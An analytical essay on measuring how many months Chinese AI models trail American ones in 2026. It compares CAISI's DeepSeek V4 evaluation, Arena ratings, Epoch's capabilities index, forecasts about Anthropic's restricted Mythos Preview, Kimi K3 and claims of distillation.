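Brand and Lambert's main objection is that V4's low rating comes from just three results, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They pointed out that CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test, and estimated the rest statistically. They also noted that nobody else can run PortBench and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

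The published scores support them on the size of the effect. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally. Among these nine tests, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total. PortBench, one of two tests in its domain, counts for a tenth. Averaging the percentages with these weights gives GPT-5.5 83 per cent and V4 63 per cent. The three disputed tests together account for about 18 points of the 20-point gap.

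On the other six tests, V4 won four and lost two against Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. Anyone who dropped the three disputed tests could therefore have used CAISI's own measurements to put V4 about three months behind instead of eight.

That doesn't make three months the better answer. On four of the remaining six tests, all three models score 90 per cent or more, so those tests barely show which model is ahead. The disputed tests still leave room for higher scores. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 also matters less than it might seem. CAISI applied the same rule to every model, so its scores are comparable with one another, though they may not be comparable with the public leaderboard. The estimated hacking score is a more serious weakness, because one incomplete result carries a fifth of the weight.

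CAISI noted that V4 looks level with American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, but not on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known tests. The two software tests seem to support this, because V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public one, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 16 on the private one, PortBench. But OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile as V4, with 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench. It also scored 32 per cent on the hacking challenges, the same as V4. CAISI's scores don't show whether OpenAI tuned its small model in the same way or the tests missing from DeepSeek's report are simply harder for all models below the top rank.

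V4's lag seems to depend on the kind of work. It is short for mathematics and science questions with definite answers, and long for hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and large programming jobs. A few days before V4 came out, Lambert (2026) warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides which capabilities they have. The equal weights in CAISI's rating are a reasonable convention, but a buyer looking for a mathematics tutor and an official worried about cyberattacks should not use the same number.

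### Simple test software, national interest and price

Brand and Lambert also criticised how CAISI ran the programming tests. It gave each model basic tools and a fixed allowance of text, whereas developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert thought such tests made porting software to another programming language look impossible, although Bun, a popular programming toolkit, had recently been ported in a change of a million lines. Their criticism is overstated, since GPT-5.5 passed 78 per cent of PortBench's checks with CAISI's basic tools.

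Simple tools may still lower some models' scores more than others'. DeepSeek's table gives V4 80.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and Opus 4.6 80.8 per cent. In CAISI's runs, V4 scored almost seven points lower than in that table, and Opus 4.6 about two points lower. CAISI's setup may have understated V4's ability, or DeepSeek's software may have inflated its score. Either way, the effect is about five points, far too little to explain gaps of more than 30.

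On the same kind of evidence, Brand and Lambert read Epoch's index as showing a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models since R1, but they thought the index shared the weakness of simple test software. Brand saw a smaller gap than Lambert, who thought closed models were further ahead than the benchmarks suggested.

The Decoder raised a different doubt, that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and there are grounds for it. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and under President Trump's AI Action Plan it must evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for an earlier evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Choosing which five domains to test was also a matter of judgement, and the inclusion of hacking,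 where V4 did worst, reflects a government's priorities.

CAISI's May evaluation of V4 is hard to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI fixed its tests in advance, published scores on which V4 beat an American flagship, and called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek also has an interest in the result, and its own tests are no more independent. The best check would be for a third party to run V4 on new private tests. Outsiders can at least repeat the public tests, because V4 is open-weight.

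A lag in months also does not account for price. The Decoder argued that a cheap model that is good enough may appeal to businesses more than the best one. CAISI measured costs but did not include them in its eight-month estimate. It found that only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, was neither much worse than V4 nor much more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out the cost of failed attempts.

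### CAISI's earlier evaluations gave no months

CAISI had evaluated Chinese models twice before. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some private. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity than V3.1, the strongest of the three. DeepSeek released an early version of V3.2 that same week, and Tom's Hardware objected that CAISI had left it out. Any such evaluation is a little out of date when it appears, which tends to exaggerate the lag.

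In a December 2025 report, CAISI considered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at its release in November, only a modest improvement on V3.1. On hacking and software tasks, it still performed below Claude Opus 4, an American model from May.

Neither report stated a lag, so the eight-month figure from May 2026 did not revise an earlier one. However, four tests appear in both the December and May results, which allows a rough comparison.

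| Test | GPT-5 (August 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 55% | 56% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 79% | 84% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 78% | 84% | 97% |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the four tests, and V4 beat GPT-5 on all four, by 3 to 11 points. If V4 is only about as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must be worse on other tests, presumably the three disputed ones. Readers cannot check this score by score because CAISI's May table leaves out GPT-5. CAISI may also have changed its settings between the two reports, and all four tests are public, so DeepSeek had eight more months than OpenAI to prepare for them.

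The December results are consistent with a lag of eight months but don't confirm it. Kimi K2 Thinking came out five and a half months after Opus 4 and still trailed it on hacking and software, so the lag on those tasks was longer than five and a half months. In mathematics, Kimi was already ahead of Opus 4. The lag thus varied by task half a year before V4, and the same variation makes V4's lag so hard to state.

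CAISI did change its finding on cost. In September 2025 it found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less. By May 2026 it found that V4 was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent.

### What 2.7 per cent means

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, in March 2026, before V4 existed. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower rating. DeepSeek's best model at the time was rated 1,424.

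Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the percentage gap is not. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the gap would become 8.4 per cent even though voters' preferences had not changed. The 39-point difference implies that users would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 per cent of the time.

Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Its own series is less encouraging for China. In February 2025 R1 was 5 points behind the best American model, so the gap grew almost eightfold in the following year. The ratings also allow a conversion into months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 to 1,503 in those 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month:

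39 points ÷ 7.5 points a month = 5 months

The same calculation puts DeepSeek's best model of March 2026 ten and a half months behind. R1 had been less than a month behind in February 2025. These estimates are crude, but when the supposedly closed gap is measured in months, it is similar to DeepSeek's and Epoch's figures.

News coverage made the change look more dramatic. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions that models answered correctly, while the new one is a fraction of a voting score, so they cannot be meaningfully compared.

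Stanford HAI acknowledged further problems with Arena. It cited research showing that companies can test several variants of a model on the site without a public record, and that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the site. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb such rankings, which the company disputed. Adaptation favours whichever developers put the most effort into it, so it could make the Chinese lag look either shorter or longer than it is.

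### What Congress heard

On 16 April 2026, shortly before V4 came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, wrote in his testimony that the best Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". He did not explain how he reached this estimate, but he included charts from Artificial Analysis and the AI Index. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch's estimate of an average lag of seven months. On the same day, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that, according to Stanford, China had nearly closed the performance gap.

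Chan's wording was vague but a fair summary of the evidence, and both DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4 would soon fit it. He treated the lag as only part of the competition. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba had planned $53 billion over three years. Chan thought this spending gap would give the United States a decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI were all that mattered, but he saw China as mainly pursuing cheaper models, wide adoption and robots.

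He also argued that Chinese labs had stayed close behind despite export controls, probably through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models. He therefore wanted to keep the controls but put most of the effort into American AI.

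## Counting models that have not been released

CAISI's eight-month estimate left out Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable American model known at the time. Anthropic had announced it three and a half weeks earlier, in April 2026, but only selected organisations could use it. In July, the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) noted the same omission in the rankings that placed Moonshot's new Kimi K3 near the top.

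Omissions like this suggest that American labs are further ahead than public comparisons show, as *AI 2027* had argued about o1. But Chinese labs also hold models before release, so only the extra time that American labs wait adds to the lag. Holding models back makes the lag grow only if that extra wait gets longer.

### Two versions of Tang Jie's remark

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), made the best-known statement of the argument at a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. He said that people excited by Chinese open-weight models might wrongly think China had overtaken the United States. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying the gap "might still be widening, because American large models are mostly still closed-source". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in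 Global AI Race* (2026) gives his reason as "the US has many models that they have not released to the public".

These are different reasons. Anyone can pay to use a closed model, so Epoch and CAISI can test it, and their estimates of the lag already include it. Only eWeek's version is about models that outsiders can't test. In a longer passage translated by ChinaTalk, Tang was talking about open source and said Chinese developers were using it to make themselves feel good, so he may have meant only that people forget closed models when they celebrate open ones.

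He did not give a number of months or name an unreleased model in either version, and he had no inside knowledge of American labs. His remark still deserves some weight because it was unhelpful to his own company in the month it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

At the same event, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a more concrete reason to suspect hidden American progress. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while serving existing customers used up most of China's. That makes unreleased American work likely, but it doesn't show how many months ahead that work is.

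### Mythos Preview's four dates

Mythos Preview is the best case for quantifying the argument, because it was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff first received an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems.

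In March Anthropic accidentally left about 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Claude Mythos model. On 26 March the company confirmed that it had finished training Mythos and that early customers were trying it, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new ‘Claude Mythos’ model with advanced reasoning features* (2026) reported.

The official announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, to use only for defensive cybersecurity. It explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

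Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. It offered the restricted group Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

Counting from February instead of April adds six weeks to the lag, and counting from June subtracts nine. The six weeks are probably an overestimate, because staff had an early version at first and the published scores come from the final one. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the model improved between the two versions.

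The February date matters most to people who worry that AI will speed up AI research, because a lab can use a model for research as soon as it works. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thought this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, because research also needs compute. On that estimate, Anthropic made less progress in six weeks of private use than it would have made in 12 weeks without AI.

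### Forecasts of when China will match it

An unreleased model at the frontier doesn't affect the backward-looking lag. scaling01 points out that Kimi K3 is well below Mythos Preview, so K3's lag is counted from the older American models it matched. To convert that figure into an internal lag, an analyst would need to know how long American labs held those models before releasing them. Mythos Preview does change the score gap at the frontier and the forward-looking lag, which is why people have mostly used it for forecasts.

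In June 2026 Elon Musk, whose company develops the rival Grok models, predicted that China would match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie replied, "Won't take that long," according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Xinmei Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that Tang expected a match before the end of 2026. Musk's forecast implies a lag of seven to ten months from Fable 5's release, and Tang's implies less than seven. Musk's lag is nine to twelve months if measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Neither man showed a calculation, and Tang had a new model of his own to promote.

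scaling01 did publish a calculation, in July. He estimated Mythos Preview's score on the ECI at 161, drew a trend line through the best Chinese models, and extended it until it reached that score. It got there on 7 March 2027, 11 months after 7 April 2026. The 90 per cent band around the line gives 8.7 to 14.4 months. Counted from mid-July, when he made the forecast, the wait would be less than eight months.

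He also extended the trends of two individual labs. On those trends, Moonshot would reach 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, so both lags would be just under nine months.

The three dates are inconsistent. The best Chinese model is by definition at least as good as Moonshot's best, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China can't reach it as late as March. The national line gives a later date because the two labs have recently improved faster than the national record did over the whole period. If their pace continues, nine months is the better forecast for China as well. But it may not continue, because choosing the two fastest labs partly selects for luck.

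### The score of 161

Mythos Preview has no score on Epoch's public ECI. Anthropic published results from its own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and warned that these results are not directly comparable with Epoch's scores. The two scales share only a few models and tests. Mythos Preview's position on Anthropic's scale was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

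scaling01 converted the result to Epoch's scale and got 161, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166. Two other conversions that he cites gave 161 and 161.5. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all three probably depend on figures that Anthropic published.

Outsiders could test Fable 5, so it provides a partial check. Its ECI is 160, with an interval from 158 to 165. scaling01 found it natural that Fable 5 should score slightly lower than Mythos Preview, because he believed it was a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training. But Anthropic called Mythos 5 an upgrade, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, judged the new models' benchmark results slightly higher than Mythos Preview's.

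If he is right, either 161 is a little too high for Mythos Preview or 160 is too low for Fable 5. The second is quite possible, because Fable 5's safeguards routed about 8 per cent of the tasks in one popular index to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Either way, the discrepancy of a point or two is small compared with the interval.

scaling01's band of 8.7 to 14.4 months covers only uncertainty about the Chinese trend, and he held Mythos Preview's score and date fixed. The interval for that score runs from 158 to 166, and those eight points equal about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, as measured by Epoch AI. For Moonshot, whose trend rises by 13.8 points a year, a target of 158 would shorten the lag from 8.6 months to six, and a target of 166 would lengthen it to almost 13. Both figures assume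 that Moonshot keeps up its pace.

A single restricted model can also change the trend on the American side. With Mythos Preview included, scaling01 found Anthropic improving by 25 ECI points a year, compared with 18.1 without it.

### Had China reached that level by December 2026?

Kimi K3 came close to Mythos Preview on the ECI. Its preliminary score, which scaling01 used for his trends, was 155.5. By September Epoch had it at 157.3, still 3.7 points below the estimate for Mythos Preview. At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would gain those 3.7 points 98 days after it announced K3 on 16 July, or by 22 October.

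Moonshot unveiled its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The timing does not establish the model's score, but it shows that K3.1 Pro could plausibly be at Mythos Preview's level. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 215 models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

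That index is a poor substitute for the ECI here, because Moonshot's models seem to score relatively better on it. When scaling01 predicted K3's ECI from its Intelligence Index score, he got 158.3, almost three points more than the preliminary ECI based on K3's own benchmark results. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and may well show the same gap, so it is unclear whether K3.1 Pro reached 161. The table gives the lag for both possibilities and for scaling01's forecast, counted from each of the four dates.

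| Counted from | If K3.1 Pro matched it on 23 October 2026 | If no Chinese model had by 5 December 2026 | If China matches it on 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, early version for staff | 7.9 months | more than 9.3 months | 12.4 months |
| 26 March, training confirmed finished | 6.9 months | more than 8.3 months | 11.4 months |
| 7 April, restricted release | 6.5 months | more than 8 months | 11.0 months |
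| 9 June, public release of Fable 5 | 4.5 months | more than 5.9 months | 8.9 months |

In the first case, Moonshot took less than seven months, the lower bound of scaling01's 90 per cent interval for it. In the second, his forecast of just under nine months could still come true in December.

A Chinese company reported a match much earlier on one cybersecurity test. In August, Zhipu said its new GLM-5.3 had outperformed Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another newsletter article, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors. If the result holds up, China matched Mythos Preview at this task a little over four months after its announcement.

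Zhipu's CyberGym score is weak evidence of a match in hacking generally. Zhipu ran the test itself, and CyberGym hardly separates the leading models any more, since OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. CyberGym also mainly measures the step before developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. In June Epoch AI had combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

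### How long labs wait

Mythos Preview was an exception, so the 15 weeks between its internal use and the release of a comparable public model are a bad guide to the usual wait. Waits seem to have been short in 2025. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, while AI 2027 had assumed three to nine. A company with rivals that close loses customers if it holds back a finished model.

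A reader of that post guessed that the public now got the best coding models only about a month after the labs' own staff. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and the reader doubted that staff were already using the newer model when the older one came out. The reader admitted this was speculation, but a company that releases a better model every ten weeks can't have held each one back for much longer than that unless the next one was ready before the previous one came out.

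scaling01 thinks waits grew in 2026. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the law on releasing models with dangerous hacking or weapons skills was unclear, and he presumed in July that GPT-6 had finished training. If so, OpenAI held it for some time after that, though no more than about three months, since Franzen's comparison in October included GPT-6 Astra. scaling01 also thinks American labs test more thoroughly for safety, which could add another month to their wait. These are an informed observer's guesses, but they supply the premise the argument needs, a reason for American labs to wait longer than Chinese ones.

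Chinese labs have unreleased models too. While presenting the Qwen3 series at the January conference, Lin said his team had "already reached 3.5". DeepSeek did not attend because, according to ChinaTalk, it was busy with a new model, presumably V4, which it released in April. In August, according to the Wall Street Journal article, several Chinese developers were building models with five to ten trillion parameters, and Z.ai was training its next flagship. People in the industry estimate that Anthropic's latest models have more than five trillion. But a model still in training does not yet add to what a lab can do, and none of these reports shows how long Chinese labs hold finished models before releasing them.

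A delay in publishing weights affects who can run or modify a model, but unlike a delay in releasing the model itself, it doesn't stop outsiders from benchmarking it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks, and Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights for 4 November, 12 days after the launch. Outsiders could test both models in the meantime.

Counting unreleased models probably adds between zero and three months to China's lag. It adds nothing if labs in both countries wait about equally long before releasing a model. If American labs normally wait 15 weeks, as with Mythos Preview, and Chinese labs wait two, Epoch's average lag rises from seven months to ten. Three more months would matter a lot to anyone deciding how long a leading lab can pause without losing its lead, but the different methods of measuring public models vary by more than that, putting DeepSeek V4 two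 to eight months behind.

### What labs would have to disclose

Analysts know the dates for Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to publish one and accidentally leaked its plans. To measure an internal lag, they need a date and a score for the same version of a model, but Anthropic gave the date of an early version and the scores of the final one. It could fix this by running both the version staff first received and the released version on the same tests and publishing the results. The tests would have to include enough of the benchmarks behind Epoch's public index that analysts would not need a conversion like scaling01's.

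Chinese models would also need to be dated from when they became available internally, or the comparison would include the wait before release on only one side. scaling01 gives this as a reason for starting in April. He did not know when other models had become available internally, so using February for Mythos Preview alone would have been inconsistent.

Companies may not want rivals to know how good their unfinished models are, but outside evaluators could compare the models without revealing that. METR and Epoch both tested Mythos Preview before its release, and another outside group tested an early snapshot on a piece of unpublished machine-learning research. The snapshot rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported these results but not the snapshot's date. It also lets some outside reviewers read passages that it removes from its public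 risk report as commercially sensitive. An evaluator with that kind of access in both countries could keep the dated scores confidential and publish only the lag in weeks.

Models that a company never releases would still be missing unless it agreed to report, within a fixed time, every model above a certain score, including those it did not plan to sell.

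## Kimi K3 and the estimates of July to December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1, and it became the second Chinese model to make people rethink China's lag within days. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model at its launch. It came out 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

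In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks for the first time". He recalled that in late 2022 some experts had put the lead at three years or more, and that R1 had helped cut it from years to months. But a lag of weeks was not new, since R1 had come out 46 days after the full o1. Both counts compare release dates and assume that the models being compared are equal.

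Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A simple count of wins would have put K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

scaling01 went through Moonshot's list. It contained 12 tests of agents (models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools), 12 of vision, eight of coding and three of reasoning and knowledge. It had no tests of long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and none of how much text a model has to write before it reaches an answer. He accepted that K3 could program about as well as the current American models, but not that it was better than them overall.

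### From 1.2 to 6.1 months behind

scaling01 then calculated K3's backward-looking lag on two indices, each in two ways. One was the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. The other was the ECI, for which he computed a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot.

| Index | Next stronger American model | Next weaker American model | Distance between trend lines |
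|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 months (Fable 5) | 1.6 months (Opus 4.8) | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 6.1 months |

Using the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index adds 3.2 months to the estimated lag, whether the comparison is with the next stronger model or between trend lines. Using the trend lines instead of the next stronger model adds 1.7 months on either index. The choice of index therefore matters about twice as much as the choice of method, and both ECI estimates are higher than both Artificial Analysis estimates.

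The trend lines give longer lags because K3 scored above the Chinese trend. Matching uses K3's score as it is, while fitting a trend line means treating part of the jump as luck until later models confirm it. scaling01 conceded that discounting the jump this way could be unfair to K3. But he saw only one or two real changes of pace in the previous five years, with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and perhaps with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither had come from making models larger, so he would have been surprised if K3's size had caused another.

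### What goes into each index

The Artificial Analysis index gives each of its benchmarks a fixed weight. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of it. The index does not adjust for difficulty, so a point on an easy test can count as much as a point on a very hard one. He thinks it measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly. K3 came third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's own list suggests that the company had focused on agents and coding.

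The ECI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of many models, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. For K3 the inputs included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, factual recall, chess puzzles and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The Artificial Analysis figure is probably more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, which has little reason to care about chess puzzles. The ECI is the better guide to how far Chinese research has come, because it is harder to raise by improving at one kind of work.

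FrontierMath was K3's clearest weakness. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so it lagged by more than seven months on this test. One reason may be that Epoch AI keeps most of the problems unpublished, so developers can't tune models to them. Another is that FrontierMath still separates strong models, while easier mathematics tests no longer do. DeepSeek V4 had shown the same weakness in April on the harder of two mathematics sets. The comparison slightly disadvantages K3 because OpenAI's Pro models use extra computing time on each question.

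Moonshot's list would not have revealed the weakness, since scaling01 found mathematics there only in a visual test and two broad question sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

K3's preliminary ECI score turned out to be too low. By September Epoch AI had it at 157.3, inside scaling01's 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2 but near the top. Epoch's trend line for the frontier passed R1's score of 139.7 in mid-November 2024 and rises by about 14 points a year. It would therefore have reached K3's score 15 months later:

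(157.3 − 139.7) ÷ 14 points a year = 1.26 years, or about mid-February 2026

That puts K3 about five months behind on the day of its release. This lag is shorter than the six months between scaling01's trend lines but more than three times the lag found by matching scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

### How much the lag shrank in July

Judging whether K3 brought China closer requires comparing several models on the same index. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each record-setting open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. By this rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, and GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was 3.4 months behind. K3 was 1.2 months behind.

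On the ECI, the lag behind Epoch's trend line was 7.6 months for Kimi K2.6 in April, 6.4 months for Qwen3.7-Max in May and about five months for K3. Both indices show a real gain of roughly one to two months over the spring's Chinese models. Most of the apparent drop in the lag from "months" to "weeks" came from using a different measure. V4 Pro was already only nine or ten weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index when CAISI, using its own tests, put it eight months behind.

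A week after K3's launch, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, published figures on the performance gap between Chinese and American models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months.

The 6 per cent figure is a gap in scores, not a lag in months, and it is for June, before K3 existed. The article linked the change to GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst, Robert Lea, mentioned Kimi only as a sign that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off".

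The two ways of counting give opposite results for GLM-5.2. The score gap reached a record low in the month of its release, but yaroslavvb's matching put it further behind in time than V4 Pro had been two months earlier. The results can differ because the measures use different tests, and because a score gap shrinks whenever the follower gains points, even if the model it has just matched is old.

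Bloomberg Intelligence also thought that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms focus on efficiency. K3 does not fit that description well. Michael Truell, the head of the coding company Cursor, had said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similar in size to Cursor's new 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 took him to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If so, K3 needed almost twice as many parameters to beat Opus 4.8. scaling01 also found that K3 reasoned less efficiently than American models, and concluded that the ECI understates both the backward-looking and forward-looking lag because it ignores size and running costs.

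### Tuning, following and copying

On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs had been improving faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025. This puzzled him, because American labs had more compute, data and talent. If China were following the same path a few months later, its curve should be no steeper than the American one.

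His first suspect was the ceiling of the index. Scores can't go above 100, and the American labs started higher, where each further point is harder to gain. A standard correction is the logit:

logit = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

The logit stretches the scale near the ends. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.41 to the logit and a rise from 80 to 90 adds 0.81, so the second counts for twice as much. Even after this correction, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's other name) reached higher speeds than the American labs.

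He had several explanations and did not choose between them. The abilities the index tests are well known, and labs can train for them directly with reinforcement learning. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which direction works. Chinese labs may have learned from American models' answers. He had also picked the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, whose bets had paid off, so he may have caught them in a lucky period.

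The ECI gives some support to the first of these. On that index Z.ai was improving by 16.2 points a year and Moonshot by 13.8, against 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic (excluding Mythos Preview). The Chinese companies' faster rate of improvement largely disappears, so whatever lifted their scores on the Artificial Analysis index had less effect on tests that are harder to target. Some of K3's strengths were real, however. It was at the frontier with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code makes experiments cheaper, which could help Moonshot build its next model.

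Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a lab with little compute can follow one with more. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from what is public. The follower avoids much of the cost of finding the method itself. This is a large saving, since research costs are, in Epoch's view, the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. R1 is an example of how quickly a lab can follow. But a lab that relies on others' methods needs someone ahead of it, so copying explains a short lag better than it would explain a Chinese lead.

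The most contested explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On the day K3 launched, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was blaming unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap, and was asking for tighter export controls. Less than two weeks later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described allegations that Moonshot had improperly extracted capabilities from American models while developing K3, and had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

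Chinese labs almost certainly queried American models on a large scale. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, including more than 23 million involving Moonshot. Anthropic is a competitor that wants tighter controls, and its figures count attempts but don't measure how much the resulting models improved. scaling01 thought that distillation had contributed something but that nobody outside the labs knew how much.

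Distillation is also hard to distinguish from tuning for well-known tests. A model trained on Claude's answers to coding tasks will improve most at coding tasks, which would raise its Artificial Analysis score more than its ECI. One would expect tuning to produce the same pattern.

### Six to seven months in cybersecurity

On 16 October Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch had estimated for open-weight models in general between January and May, but close to the six months its stricter test had given on the same data. The new estimate covers only one skill, so the difference is not evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind since May.

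In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym. A lag of six to seven months across cybersecurity as a whole suggests that this success did not carry over to other hacking tasks.

A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. When developers repair a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the web browser Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases. Defenders need to know whether an openly available model can do this at all, and they can't tell that from a lag in months.

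### Where the nine months came from

A longer estimate began to circulate in late November. Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of "up to nine months" in the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware news analysis published on 27 November, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

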